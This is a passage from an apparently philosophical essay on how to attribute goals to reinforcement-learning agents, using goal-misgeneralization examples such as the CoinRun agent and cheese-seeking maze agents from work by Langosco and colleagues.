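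The method attributes goals without referring to any component, but its results depend on which goals and rules the researchers include and how plausible they assume each one is. Langosco and colleagues admit that these choices are hard to make well and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

The interpretationist method also leaves out how the system would learn. The cheese agent with the twin's reward predictor behaves exactly like the original at first, so under this method both would have the same goal, although the altered agent is about to learn to go for the grapes. An interpretationist can reply that a good interpretation should cover what the agent would do after more learning. This is reasonable, but predicting that requires knowing which part is different. The interpretationist can still deny that this part is the desire.

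Sometimes the interpretationist is right that there is no further fact about what an agent wants. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's distinction between two reasons why behaviour may fail to reveal a reward function. The first is that some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, never affect which policies are best. The second is that the agent has not yet met a situation that would distinguish two candidate reward functions. The two agents with and without a shaping bonus resemble the first case. They value some states differently but would behave alike in any situation, so it's reasonable to say that they want the same things. The CoinRun agent is an example of the second, because nobody could tell "move right" from "move to the wall" until the researchers made the wall permeable.

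Even after every test, it may remain unclear what an agent wants, either because the theory is too vague or because of a feature of the agent. The theory is too vague if the agent's workings are definite but the theory doesn't specify how to classify them. For example, the reward theory doesn't specify whether imagining cheese counts as representing it as present, and a distributed theory may not specify how many elements are enough. A more precise theory would resolve such cases, but learning more about the agent would not.

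By contrast, the unclarity about the CoinRun agent's goal comes from the agent itself. Its training never separated the coin from the wall or the right-hand side, and its actor and critic generalized from that training in different ways. A theory that assigned it one exact goal would claim more than the facts support, like a biographer who says definitely whether a deeply ambivalent man wanted to marry. Making the goal clearer requires changing the agent. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

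The cheese agent with the twin's policy has both problems. Its parts really do conflict, and more learning would end the conflict. All three theories in the table would then imply that the agent wants cheese, but they would still differ on whether it had wanted the grapes it ate before then.
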